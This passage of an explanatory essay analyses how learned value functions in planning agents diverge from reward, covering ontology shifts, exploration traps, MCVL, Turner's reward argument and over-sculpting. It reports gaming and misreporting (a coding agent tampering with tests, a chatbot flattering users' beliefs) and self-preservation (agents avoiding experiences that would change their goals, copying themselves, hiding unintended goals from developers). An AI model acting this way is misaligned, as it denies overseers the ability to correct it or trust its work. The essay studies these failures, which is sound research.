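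Penalizing plans whose values are uncertain might make a planner less likely to favour overrated ones. A common way to estimate this uncertainty is to train several critics and measure how much they disagree. In Spieler and Behnke's tests with BMPC on the running dog, disagreement was informative but far from perfect, with a rank correlation of 0.68 with the size of the value error when the standard planner chose the actions. Penalizing disagreement improved BMPC's scores slightly in two of three test suites but lowered TD-MPC2's in all three.

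Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, apply such a penalty only to the value at the end of each plan. Their method, PL-MPC, starts from Lin and colleagues' version of TD-MPC2. It also uses longer training targets and gives more weight to imitating the planner's actions in episodes that earned a high return. They compared it with the earlier methods on 13 humanoid tasks, including these:

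| Humanoid task | TD-MPC2 | Lin and colleagues' method | BMPC | PL-MPC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running | 196 | 852 | 358 | 658 |
| Sliding | 210 | 902 | 498 | 910 |
| Sitting (hard version) | 744 | 821 | 576 | 635 |
| Hurdles | 86 | 199 | 165 | 466 |
| Balancing (hard version) | 102 | 98 | 104 | 387 |

TD-MPC2's scores come from published runs of two million steps, while the other methods had three million, so shorter training may explain part of its deficit. Still, the large gains in running and sliding agree with what Lin and colleagues reported. Their method did not help with the hard balancing task, where the agent still lacked a good strategy even though its policy network matched the planner better.

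Without the penalty for disagreement, PL-MPC's average score fell from 466 to 296 on hurdles and from 387 to 206 on hard balancing. Each version was trained only three times, and results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 200 and 255 for the full method. Boyalakuntla and colleagues did not measure the critic's accuracy, so the higher scores with the penalty don't establish that the critic's value errors shrank.

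### How much planning ahead reduces the dependence on values

A planner adds up predicted rewards for a few steps before it uses the value function. At γ = 0.99 and H = 3, the settings that Lin and colleagues used, the value at the end of the plan keeps 97% of its weight, so planning three steps ahead reduces the effect of any error in it by only 3%.

Lin and colleagues derive a much larger benefit for the agent's overall performance. By their calculation, a given value error can cost a planning agent only

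$$\frac{\gamma^{H-1}(1-\gamma)}{1-\gamma^{H}}$$

times as much, in the worst case, as it can cost an agent that looks one step ahead. For these settings the factor is about 0.33. But the derivation counts the error at the end of the plan once every three steps, which is correct only for an agent that carries out all three steps before planning again. TD-MPC2 plans again after every step. The reduction that can be guaranteed is then γ^(H−1), or 0.98, a more cautious figure that Lin and colleagues also give.

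Replanning at every step can multiply a small error. In one example, an agent faces an endless series of forks. At each fork, it can go straight, which gives zero reward from then on, or take a detour that gives a reward of −1.9 and leads to the next fork. The best possible return is 0 everywhere. The learned values are correct except in two places on each straight road: they are 1 too high two steps after the fork and 1 too low three steps after it.

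With a horizon of three steps, going straight scores 0.97 × (−1) = −0.97. Taking the detour and then going straight for two steps scores −1.9 + 0.97 = −0.93, so the agent takes the detour. It plans again at each fork and gets the same result, so it takes detours forever, for a return of −1.9/(1 − 0.99) = −190, although no learned value is off by more than 1. If it had carried out the whole first plan, it would have lost only 1.9. It never reaches the states whose values it misjudges, so its experience does not correct those values.

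This is a worst case, and real planners usually help. In Spieler and Behnke's tests, TD-MPC2 averaged 657 on the DeepMind Control tasks with its planner and 367 with the policy network alone. Both the planner and the policy network depend on the same critic, so the improvement shows that searching is useful, but not that the agent depends less on accurate values.

A longer horizon reduces the weight of the final value, but slowly. At γ = 0.99, halving that weight takes 69 steps. The plan then depends on 69 consecutive predictions from the world model. If each has a 1% chance of a serious mistake, about half of all plans contain at least one. Spieler and Behnke found that lengthening the horizon sometimes made their agent worse, which they attribute to inaccurate predictions beyond the horizon used to train the model.

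## New concepts and experience the agent chooses for itself

Making an agent's world model more accurate can still disrupt its values, because the value function takes the world model's concepts as input. When a concept changes, the value of everything it applies to can change too, without any new reward.

### When a concept changes

In *My AGI Threat Model*, Byrnes imagines an AGI that has been scrupulously helpful for seven years. It then reads a philosophy book, becomes convinced that everything has a mind, and no longer values human lives more than the lives of ants.

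Suppose the agent's value function adds 10 to a plan's value for each being it saves that has a mind, and the agent's concept of a mind covers people but not ants. Saving one person is worth 10, and saving an anthill of 10,000 ants is worth 0. If the agent's concept of a mind changes to include ants, saving the anthill becomes worth 100,000, even though the weight is still 10 and the agent has received no reward that supports the new value.

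This change does not affect the reward function, which has its own inputs. If the old values predicted reward correctly, the whole shift in values is error. Agents that replay stored experience are partly protected because they apply their new concepts to old observations and refit the values to the rewards that followed. But the stored experience may not include the relevant choices, such as one between a person and an anthill.

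In another of Byrnes's examples, a programmer gives an AGI the goal "Do what I want you to do". At first the AGI has a primitive understanding of psychology and treats the programmer as a single rational agent, so the goal is well defined. Later it learns that the programmer's wants contradict each other, depend on context, and come from a brain made of neurons. It is then no longer clear what "what I want" refers to. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) adds that other people can change a person's goals, and that it is hard to find a principled line between good advice and manipulation. An agent that learns this could satisfy its goal by changing what the programmer wants.

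### Carrying a goal over to a new model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposes a way to translate a goal when the agent's ontology, its model of what exists, changes. In one example, an agent must keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. LessWrong's *ontological crisis* page compares such an agent to a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild their goals.

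De Blanc's agent has a utility function U, which gives each state s of the old model a number. To evaluate a state x of the new model, the agent asks which old states x might correspond to, and averages their utilities:

$$U'(x) = \sum_s \varphi(s \mid x)\,U(s)$$

Here φ(s|x) is the probability that new state x corresponds to old state s. To find φ, de Blanc also uses a map from the old states to the new ones. With a good pair of maps, the agent can translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should predict similar observations. De Blanc's program searches for the maps that minimize the total mismatch.

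He tested this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent starts with a model in which the corridor has four locations, then discovers it has five. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Across ten runs, the search got stuck in several different solutions, and the map below comes from the best run. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, in which each step to the right adds 1.

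| New location | Old location it corresponds to | Utility, right end only | Utility, 1 per step right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The results are sensible, but de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says he only wants to open discussion of the subject. The method works only for models that have finitely many states and share the same actions and observations, and it takes too much computation for large ones. It also assumes that a programmer wrote the utility function for a model the programmer understands, whereas MuZero and TD-MPC2 learn both. Because φ depends only on what the models predict, it gives no reason to value two new states differently if they look and behave alike. It therefore may not help with the agent that changed its mind about ants,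 since that agent may predict their behaviour exactly as before.

De Blanc mentions that it would be easier to define the goal by the agent's inputs, such as its reward signal, because the possible inputs stay the same. He rejects this approach because reward is only a proxy for the changes that designers want in the world, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal. If the aim is only to predict reward, the agent can relearn its values from a fixed reward function, but it may have to act on the new values before any reward corrects them.

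### Fuzzy concepts in unfamiliar cases

Byrnes returned to this problem in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), where he calls it concept extrapolation. He describes the concepts people want an AGI to value, such as helpfulness or human flourishing, as fuzzy bundles of associations that shift as the agent learns and thinks more. The associations agree in familiar cases, but an unfamiliar action may fit some of them well and others badly. His example of such an action, for an agent that values accepting human control and correction, is talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith.

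The light and the sound were the same kind of case, since the agent valued them correctly together but not separately. Byrnes doesn't claim to know what an AGI would do when a concept splits like this. The AGI might form a preference almost at random, dislike every option and do nothing, or build new concepts that start with no value and leave it indifferent.

Byrnes thinks people underestimate the danger because "human flourishing" is largely another way of saying "good". A person who asks whether some strange future counts as flourishing imagines it from several angles and notices how they feel about it. In his terms, they are consulting their own innate reward function, which is why the concept seems to extend well to new cases. An AGI without human social instincts has only the learned associations to judge by.

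One reader replied that Claude Opus, a language model, can already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases. Its intuitions come from human writing and from later training on a set of written principles. The reader thinks much of human morality also comes from culture and explicit reasoning, and gives the example of utilitarian ideas, which few people had before the 18th century but some now feel strongly. Byrnes accepts that today's language models, which imitate human text, are basically fine. But he argues that strange science-fiction cases aren't truly new to them, because the internet is full of such stories and people's reactions to them.

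The reply shows that a system can extend moral concepts sensibly without human instincts, but it is weaker evidence about an agent that learns its values from reward alone, because that agent has no comparable record of human judgements to draw on. Sound verbal reasoning also doesn't guarantee that a critic will learn sound values. The same reader says researchers still have to work out how to turn verbal moral intuitions into a value function that the model "feels viscerally".

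Byrnes would prefer concepts so precise that they apply unambiguously in any future the agent could bring about, but he knows of none that would also be safe and useful for a powerful agent to pursue. He expects failures of extrapolation to be blatant, though he admits this is more a hunch than an argument. Others he cites expect milder failures, such as philosophical mistakes or a future that is good but not as good as it could have been.

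### Desires that work against each other

A single reward function can also leave an agent with conflicting desires. Byrnes likes the idea of eating candy because it tastes good, and the idea of not eating it because that is healthy. He expects reward to attach value to many concepts in this way, and calls the result unstable. When he isn't hungry, his desire for candy is weak, and his desire to be healthy can lead him to throw out all the candy and make it harder to buy more.

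An AGI's designers might choose a reward function to balance several motivations, but one of them could suppress the rest, and Byrnes doubts anyone could predict which. A reward function that expresses one coherent goal might help, but what looks like one goal to a person may become several when the agent learns it through its own concepts.

A correct value function weighs gains against losses, so a conflict between them is not in itself a value error. Suppose that eating candy gives an agent a reward of 6 when it is hungry and 1 when it is full, and always reduces later reward by 4 by harming its health. Eating candy is then worth 2 when the agent is hungry and −3 when it is full. An agent with correct values would skip the candy when full but keep it for later. An agent would throw the candy out only if it judged tomorrow's candy by how much it values candy now. That mistake would then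 persist, because with no candy in the house the agent would never get the experience that would correct it.

### One bad result

An agent can stop getting the experience that would correct its value estimates even when its desires don't conflict. Suppose it repeatedly chooses between a safe option that always gives a reward of 1 and a risky one that gives 0 or 4 with equal probability. The risky option is better, since its average reward is 2. The agent tries each option once, then always takes the one with the higher average reward so far, choosing the risky one if the averages are equal.

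Half the time the first risky try pays 0. The agent's estimate is then 0, which is less than 1, so it never tries that option again and loses an average of 1 on every later choice. If the first try pays 4, the agent continues, but a run of bad luck can still bring the average below 1. The probability q that this ever happens, counting the first try, satisfies

$$q = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,q^4$$

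because each 0 moves the agent's total one unit closer to the point where it gives up, and each 4 moves it three units away. The solution below 1 is about 0.54, so the agent permanently abandons the better option in 54% of cases.

Overestimates don't last in the same way, because the agent tries the options it overrates and corrects its estimates. It therefore ends up with roughly correct values for the things it still does and values that are too low for some of the things it has stopped doing. Measuring errors only on the agent's recent experience would miss these underestimates. Some overestimates do persist. In the six-state example, the planner stayed away from an overvalued state because the route to it had low reward.

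Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as information restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove and afterwards avoided cold ones too. They used it to explain why people and organizations seem to dislike risk. The agent above doesn't dislike risk, but it ends up with the safe option more often than not. If the other option gave a reward of exactly 2 every time, the agent would never abandon it.

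An agent's estimate of an option can be biased even if the agent never avoids that option completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell extends the theory to learners that try an option less often when it looks inferior. Suppose the agent tries the risky option nine more times if the first result was 4, but only once more if it was 0. Its expected average is then (4 + 9 × 2)/10 = 2.2 in the first case and (0 + 2)/2 = 1 in the second. Across both cases the estimate averages 1.6, although the option is worth 2 and each result is unbiased.

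### Rules for going back

Designers use several exploration rules to bring an agent back to options it has given up on:

| Rule | Why the agent returns to the risky option | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice on a fraction ε of steps | At ε = 0.1, chance selects it on 5% of steps | The agent keeps making random choices after it has learned enough |
| High starting estimates | Several bad results are needed to wear the estimate down | Bad luck after that can still end exploration |
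| Bonus for options the agent has rarely tried | The bonus grows until the option looks best again | The agent also retries options that really are bad |
| Random draws from each option's plausible values (Thompson sampling) | After a single try, a high value is still plausible | The agent needs a good measure of its own uncertainty |

Under the bonus rule, the agent takes the option with the highest sum of estimated value and bonus. A common bonus is √(ln t / n), where t is the number of choices so far and n is the number of times the agent has taken that option. Suppose the risky option paid 0 on its only try and the agent has taken the safe option nine times. The risky option then scores 0 + 1.517 = 1.517 and the safe option scores 1 + 0.506 = 1.506, so the agent tries the risky option again after ten choices. Because ln t has no upper limit, the agent never abandons an option permanently.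 High starting estimates only make permanent avoidance less likely.

Random exploration is less likely to find an undervalued reward that is many steps away. If the reward is 20 steps away and the agent's current values favour the wrong one of two actions at every step, ε-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1 reaches it with probability 0.05²⁰, or about once in 10²⁶ attempts. An agent does better if it plans toward unfamiliar states, so that the exploration bonus guides the whole route. The bonus in MuZero's search doesn't do this by itself because it applies to imagined actions, and when the search reaches an undervalued state, the critic usually supplies the same low value as before.

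Exploration can also be the wrong choice, because an agent that damages itself on a hot stove may have no further chance to learn.

### Avoiding experience on purpose

The agent in the two-option example abandons the risky option by mistake. Byrnes points out that an agent might also avoid an experience on purpose, because it expects the reward to change its desires in a way it doesn't want. He calls this deliberate incomplete exploration. For example, he has never smoked cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. An agent can only do this if it understands itself and its situation well enough to foresee how the reward would change it.

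Suppose an agent currently values the success of some project at 10 and everything else at 0. Its world model predicts that a certain experience would bring a reward of 50, but that value learning would then make the agent pursue that experience and neglect the project, cutting the project's chance of success from 90% to 10%. By the agent's current values, avoiding the experience scores 9 and trying it scores 1, so the agent avoids it. The value it assigns to trying the experience therefore stays far below the reward the experience would bring. Learning more about the world does not correct this, because the agent already predicts the reward.

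This depends on how the agent scores its plans. A planner like TD-MPC2's adds predicted rewards to the score, so it would include the 50 and seek out the experience. An agent would deliberately avoid the experience only if it judged predicted outcomes by what it currently values, as the agent in Byrnes's threat model does.

Almost any goal about the distant future gives that kind of agent a reason to avoid such changes, because the goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent keeps pursuing it. Byrnes imagines a man partway through a years-long nuclear disarmament project who is offered a drug that would leave him at peace with the world as it is. The man refuses because he wants the project to succeed. Byrnes expects any true AGI to have desires about the future, since it would be ineffective without them.

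Byrnes nevertheless treats this as a very strong default, not a certainty. An agent can have other desires, and some may lead it to accept a change or even look for one. People fear brainwashing, but many are glad their desires have changed over the decades and think they have grown wiser. Byrnes admits that a cynic would call this rationalization, since nobody has much choice about the change. An agent might also want to prevent a change but be unable to.

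A reader doubted that the human example carries over to much more capable agents, because ordinary people may not pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them. The reader added that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had tried to design a stable motivation without the incentive to protect goals and had found it unexpectedly hard. But the reader also gave an example of a desire that people don't try to protect. Someone who dislikes a smelly passage on the way to work doesn't mind wearing a mask that blocks the smell. The argument that agents will protect their goals therefore applies to goals about the future, and much less to immediate likes and dislikes.

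From the programmers' point of view, the avoidance can keep good values from being corrupted or bad ones from being corrected. Byrnes's examples of this behaviour are people, so they show that it is possible but not how likely it is in a trained AI system.

### Checking an experience before learning from it

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, deliberately built such a check into a learning algorithm. Their method, MCVL, controls which experiences the agent may learn from but does not affect where the agent goes. It is meant to prevent specification gaming when the reward function contains a mistake.

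The agent first trains a reward model and an action-value function on data without any gaming. After each new step in the environment, it does the following:

1. It compares the reward with the reward model's prediction. If they are close, it stores the experience as usual.
2. If they differ, it makes two copies of its networks and trains them for the same number of updates, typically 5,000 in the simpler tasks. One copy trains with the new experience and the other without it.
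3. It simulates the policies of both copies from the same starting states, usually 20 times for 30 steps each.
4. It scores both with its present reward model and, at the end of each run, its present action values, as a planner would.
5. If learning from the experience would lower the score, it discards the experience and restarts the episode. Otherwise it stores the experience.

In one test, an agent steps on arrows to move a box, and its designers want the box to go up. A faulty cell at the bottom gives a reward of 5, but collecting it repeatedly also moves the box down. An ordinary agent learns to do this. MCVL predicts that learning from this reward would lead to a policy that moves the box down. Its current values rate that policy as worse, so it discards the experience. In another version, the agent can collect the 5 without interfering with the box. MCVL rejects nothing in that version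 and learns the best policy, so it doesn't reject every surprising reward.

Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the scores are within ε of the return the designers intend, MCVL rejects any experience that would lower that return by more than 2ε, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. If every simulated step is accurate, ε is at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R + \gamma^n\,\varepsilon_Q$$

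where n is the number of simulated steps, and ε_R and ε_Q are the largest errors of the reward model and the action values, measured against the intended reward. With n = 30 and γ = 0.95, errors of 0.05 and 1 give 0.79 + 0.21 = 1. The check is then certain to catch only experiences that would cost more than 2.

They ran the method ten times on each of four grid games and three simulated robots, all with added false sources of reward. In all seven tasks, it performed comparably to an agent trained on the intended reward, while ordinary agents exploited the false rewards. For the first stage, the robots needed only data from random movement, which rarely triggered the false rewards, but the grid games needed a safe version with the false rewards removed. Training the robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual.

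In further tests, MCVL without its first stage of training did no better than an ordinary agent in the box game. Checking after a single update also failed, because the policy changes only once the critic rates the new behaviour higher, and by then the agent's own scores are already higher for that behaviour. Another test removed the check and froze the reward model after the first stage, while the policy and critic kept learning. This simpler agent matched the one trained on the intended reward in five of the seven tasks, so an accurate early reward model was enough in those five.

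The check made a clear difference in a game where the agent is penalized for crossing a certain cell only if a supervisor is present, although the designers want it to avoid the cell either way. The agent with the frozen model did far worse there than MCVL. But with ten supervisors on the screen instead of one, MCVL detected harmful experiences less consistently, because its reward model had not been trained on such screens. The main experiments used the environment's true dynamics for the simulations. In a game where a bucket makes every tomato look watered, MCVL worked only with a transition model that tracked the tomatoes' real state. A learned transition model was sufficient in the box game, the only game where one was tested.

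MCVL is designed to keep some of the agent's values from matching the reward it receives, which is useful if the early values are better than the reward function. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a poor start can entrench bad preferences. For example, the CoinRun agent's critic assigned value to the end wall whether or not the coin was there. If a reward model had learned the same mistake, a visit to a wall without a coin would bring a surprising reward of 0. Training on that experience would lead to a policy that puts less effort into reaching walls. That policy would score worse under the agent's current values, so the check would discard the experience that could have corrected them.

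## Whether more training brings values closer to reward, and whether that is good

MCVL's check stops some rewards from changing an agent's values. An ordinary agent learns from every reward it receives, and Byrnes has given two accounts of the result that seem to conflict. In *My AGI Threat Model*, in 2021, he asked whether the value function would become a better and better approximation of summed reward, and answered, "Maybe sometimes (especially with simple reward functions), but not reliably", and perhaps not at all with the techniques developers will have when they build such an agent. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, in 2025, he wrote that learning tends to make an AGI's desires "an ever-closer match to the reward function". He was warning in 2021 that values will miss the reward, and in 2025 that they will fit it too well, including the parts that the designers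 got wrong.

### Where the pressure works

The two answers are compatible, because the first describes where the values end up and the second describes the direction in which updates push them. A reward corrects the estimates behind what the agent has just done, but not its estimates for things it never does. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes says that TD learning tends to shape the value function into an approximation of the reward, but that the two diverge in situations unlike those in training.

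In a comment on his post *Reward Function Design* (2025), he says that most reinforcement learning algorithms produce an agent that maximizes reward after infinite time in a finite environment that the agent has fully explored. Outside this limiting case, he says, "all bets are off". Some algorithms that use function approximation can fail even in the limiting case. In the two-state example, the weight could grow without limit although the agent kept updating both states.

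His emphasis changed between the two posts. In 2021 he expected the final value function to depend in a messy way on the reward function, the environment and the details of how the agent understood the world. In 2025 he told a reader that goal misgeneralization usually corrects itself in an agent that never stops learning, because the agent acts on the mistaken value, gets a different reward than it expected, and updates the value. He made exceptions for irreversible actions, such as the agent copying itself to other computers, and for situations that the agent avoids on purpose.

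In that exchange he was assuming future algorithms good enough to do original science or run a company, and such algorithms would have to explore a wide range of strategies. His 2021 answer also covered the techniques that developers might actually have. So one can hold both views and expect the value function to match the reward function more closely as algorithms improve.

Simple reward functions may be the easiest for an agent's values to match, but also the ones that designers should least want them to match. Other things being equal, a reward for correct answers to math problems should be easier for a critic to predict than one that depends on whether a person is better off. KataGo's misjudged rings show, however, that a critic can still mispredict a simple reward. Byrnes expects developers to start with simple rewards like the one for math problems, and he is certain that these will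 give an AGI goals that nobody wants.

### A critic that learns the overseer's mistakes

More training may bring values closer to reward because early lessons need not last. The same reader had suggested that an AI's values might form while it was still too weak to force people to give it good ratings. Byrnes compared this to saying that a chess program that learns early on that losing its queen is bad will never recognize a good queen sacrifice. He also pointed out that people 100,000 years ago had no ice cream, video games or fentanyl, but people today pursue them because they strongly trigger the brain's reward function.

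*[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?* works through the argument for a chatbot whose critic predicts human ratings. The critic can read the internal state of the chatbot's world model, which contains two things it could compare with a proposed answer:

- What the model itself believes. A critic that lowers the score when the answer conflicts with this values honesty.
- What the user believes, which the model represents because it has to predict the user's reply. A critic that lowers the score when the answer conflicts with this values telling users what they already think.

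The two comparisons are about equally complex, so simplicity doesn't favour honesty. Accuracy favours the second, because a critic that uses it still predicts the rating correctly when the user misses a falsehood from the chatbot or marks down a true answer by mistake, and the honest critic doesn't.

Suppose the rating is 1 when the user thinks an answer is true and −1 otherwise, and the user misjudges one answer in ten. A critic that tracks the user's beliefs predicts every rating exactly. A critic that tracks only honesty can do no better than predict 0.8 for true answers and −0.8 for false ones, with an average squared error of 0.36. If better oversight cuts the user's mistakes to one in a hundred, that error falls to about 0.04. Honesty then predicts the ratings almost as well as the user's beliefs do, but still less accurately.

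The post's author warns that a real critic may learn something much messier than either rule. The argument also holds only if training includes cases where the two rules disagree and the world model represents the user's beliefs well enough for the critic to use them. Without these conditions, the critic can't predict the user's mistakes, and honesty may remain its best predictor of reward.

### Why an agent might not pursue reward

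Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reinforcement learning probably won't produce agents whose main goal is reward, contrary to what people expect. Turner, an AI-safety researcher, calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward.

In one of Turner's examples, a person presses a button to reward an AI each time it puts trash in a trash can. Each press strengthens the computations that led the AI to do this, and those computations are about trash. Later the AI realizes that it could press the button itself, but that doing so would strengthen its tendency to press and it would then stop putting trash away. Since it cares about trash, it leaves the button alone. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI can foresee this, because an accidental press early in training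 would make it more likely to press again.

One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. Suppose reward comes only from reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red thing. Training then favours agents that head for red things as strongly as it favours agents that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce people who try to maximize it.

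Turner also denies that convergence theorems settle the matter. Suppose taking a drug on the other side of the world would bring an enormous reward. Under the theorems' conditions, updates carry that value back from state to state until it reaches the agent's current state, and the agent sets off to get the drug. In reality, people can decide never to try the drug. An AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so Turner expects capable agents not to explore that way.

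Turner's argument conflicts with the case for convergence less than its title suggests. A critic trained on presses of the button would learn to rate the button highly, but Turner argues that a sensible agent would not press it. An agent can also exploit an overseer's mistakes without caring about reward. The chatbot that tells users what they already think may have no concept of reward, even though its critic predicts the ratings perfectly. Even if Turner is right about what agents want, their values could still converge on summed reward in the situations they meet.

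His argument depends on what the agent learns to value first. He expects it to start valuing something that accompanies reward before it has a chance to value reward itself, and then to protect what it values. *Reward is the optimization target of capabilities* describes a similar effect in gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps. Training refines the strategies the agent already has, so it may never reach a very different strategy that involves cheating, even if cheating would earn more reward.

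The post notes that researchers are trying to build systems that maximize reward. If one training run settles on a mediocre strategy, they can change the exploration rule or the tasks and start again. Path dependence within a single run is therefore weaker evidence about the agents they eventually keep.

### Searching for reward or for learned value

In September 2023 Turner added a note that his essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly and do not plan. A critic had objected online that reward is plainly the target of model-based algorithms, since a tree search looks for the actions that lead to the most reward. Turner agreed that such a search optimizes reward and said he should have stated the essay's scope at the start.

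Turner later clarified this concession, saying that a system optimizes reward if most of its power comes from searching for outcomes with high explicit reward. AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, searches mainly for positions that a learned value function rates highly. In his view, the system as a whole doesn't optimize reward, because the value function may have learned to favour something that merely accompanied reward in the past. He added that the essay's lesson applies beyond the model-free methods it analysed.

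A planner like TD-MPC2's falls between these cases, because it adds up predicted rewards for a few steps and then relies on a learned value. Suppose the AI with the button plans three steps ahead with γ = 0.99. It has never pressed the button, but its world model correctly predicts that pressing would give a reward of 1 at every step. Walking toward some trash instead would give no reward within three steps. If the learned values at the end of the two plans are equal, pressing scores 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97 more. The AI presses the button even though its value function gives the button no special value, and learning then raises that value.

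An agent that judged both plans only by their learned values would have no reason to prefer the button. Turner's argument therefore applies best to agents that plan this way, such as the one in Byrnes's threat model, and least to planners with accurate reward predictions and long horizons. But the button example shows that even over three steps, predicted rewards can determine which plan an agent chooses when the plans' learned values are close.

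People plan, and many say they would refuse to spend their lives in a machine that gave them only wonderful experiences. Both sides of the dispute predict this refusal, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. On Turner's account, people refuse because they have come to value other things, such as their families. A researcher with a background in neuroscience replied that people do pursue reward but estimate it badly. On this account, they picture a few vivid outcomes, and the thought of an abandoned family outweighs all the machine's pleasures. A better planner would then be more likely to accept.

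### Whether learning continues after deployment

An agent can correct a value only if it is still learning when it meets the relevant case. Byrnes assumes that an AGI will keep learning while in use, and gave several reasons in 2021. For example, if the AGI is told in a conversation that it could try differentiating both sides of an equation, it has to remember the idea and learn when it is worth trying, which means giving the idea a value. If the AGI is trying to invent a better microscope and finds that a smaller laser would make this possible, its value function has to start assigning a high value to a smaller laser.

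Demski found this account of development implausible. He replied that the field was concentrating on offline training, and that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had convinced people that a system trained on enough variety will learn how to learn. Such a system can use a new idea from a conversation without changing its weights. Demski thought that memory networks and other architectural changes could plausibly handle the remaining cases. Byrnes doubted that a system like GPT-3 could do what people want from AGI unless its weights kept changing.

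If Demski is right, the value function stops moving toward summed reward when training ends. The agent may still adapt, but through a procedure it learned in training, which may not use reward to correct anything. In the experiment with coloured spheres, for instance, the agent received the negative rewards as inputs but kept following the wrong guide. *Two notions of a goal* draws a related distinction between an agent after a training cut-off, which only optimizes its actions, and a continual learner, such as a person, which also keeps learning what to aim for.

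Continued learning has both a benefit and a drawback for the designers, because the updates that correct a misgeneralized goal also teach the agent about any mistakes in the reward function that it encounters after deployment.

### When a better match makes behaviour worse

Marklund and colleagues observe that reward functions are rarely perfect, whether hand-written or learned. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent earned points by spinning in circles, although its designers wanted it to follow the course. This is specification gaming, in which an agent gets high reward in a way its designers did not intend. A critic that predicted the points accurately would have assigned a higher value to circling than to following the course.

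The harm can appear suddenly, even if the learned values move steadily closer to the reward. Suppose a coding agent can solve a problem for a reward of 8 or tamper with the tests for a reward of 10. Its designers value a solution at 8 and tampering at −20. The agent's estimate for solving is already 8, and its estimate for tampering starts at 0. The agent occasionally tampers while exploring, and each time its estimate for tampering moves halfway toward 10.

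| Times the agent has tampered | Learned value of tampering | Value error | What the agent prefers | Worth to the designers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −10 | Solving | 8 |
| 1 | 5 | −5 | Solving | 8 |
| 2 | 7.5 | −2.5 | Solving | 8 |
| 3 | 8.75 | −1.25 | Tampering | −20 |

Byrnes calls it over-sculpting when updates have shaped the agent's desires to fit the reward function so closely that the agent exploits the function's mistakes. Under-sculpting is the opposite problem, where the agent's desires don't fit the reward function because it has had too few updates, or none in some situations. In his terms, specification gaming happens when updates make motivations worse, and goal misgeneralization happens when the agent lacks updates it needed. The designers of the coding agent would want updates to stop before it tampers a third time. The CoinRun agent, whose reward function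 was right, needed more updates from levels where the coin was somewhere else.

Over-sculpting at least makes an agent easier to reason about. People can study the reward function and look for strategies that would earn high reward, though they will miss some, especially those that depend on technology nobody has invented yet. An under-sculpted agent's desires depend on which ones it acquired first, and therefore on its training environment, its inductive biases and perhaps its random starting weights. Byrnes considers this a minor problem compared with concept extrapolation, in which a concept the agent values no longer has a clear meaning in unfamiliar cases.

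Developers currently handle both kinds of failure by trial and error. They train an agent, see what it does, and change the reward function or the environment if they don't like the result. Byrnes expects this to work well until agents become good enough at planning to foresee these interventions. An agent with goals its developers didn't intend could then hide them, and the developers would see no reason to intervene.

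### Stopping the updates

One remedy for over-sculpting is to stop training the critic before it learns the reward function's mistakes. *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?* lists this as a possible approach, along with trying to keep the AI from knowing about reward or modelling the people who give it. Stopping early can work only if the agent learns the intended goal before it learns those mistakes.

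According to Byrnes's summary, John Wentworth's *Alignment by Default* (2020) contrasts a model of what people actually value with a model of how the training data came about. The second fits the data better because it also predicts the data's flaws, but it is more complicated. Some form of regularization, which discourages a network from fitting every detail of its data, might then leave the agent with the model of what people value. Engineers stop training early for a similar reason, since networks often learn broad patterns before they fit noise.

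The chatbot example shows how much simpler honesty would have to be for training to favour it. Suppose training minimizes the critic's squared error plus a penalty for complexity. If the user misjudges one answer in ten, the penalty for honesty must be at least 0.36 lower than the penalty for the rule about the user's beliefs. If the user misjudges one in a hundred, a difference of about 0.04 is enough. If both rules are equally simple, the penalty gives honesty no advantage. Wentworth's hope is therefore most plausible where feedback is accurate and the intended concept is simpler.

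Byrnes doubts that an agent usually learns the intended goal first. Avoiding being misleading and avoiding getting caught both require an agent to model what the other person believes. He is "pretty sure" that the agent would learn to avoid getting caught first, because getting caught is directly connected to the other person's annoyance, which the agent can observe. The agent would then be learning the wrong goal from the first update, and there would be no good moment to stop training. This is Byrnes's judgement, and he cites no experiment. The order might be different for an agent that already had a detailed concept of honesty before its critic began to learn.

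Freezing the value function could also make an agent less capable, because the agent could no longer form new habits. Byrnes thinks planning with an up-to-date world model could make up for much of this loss, and that any new desires the agent needed could stay weak.

In his own examples, developers block only some updates. In a plan he published in 2023, they would find a concept such as human flourishing inside the AGI and edit the critic so that the AGI desires it very strongly. The AGI would keep learning, but no other desire could become comparably strong. He has since become more pessimistic about this plan because of the concept extrapolation problem.

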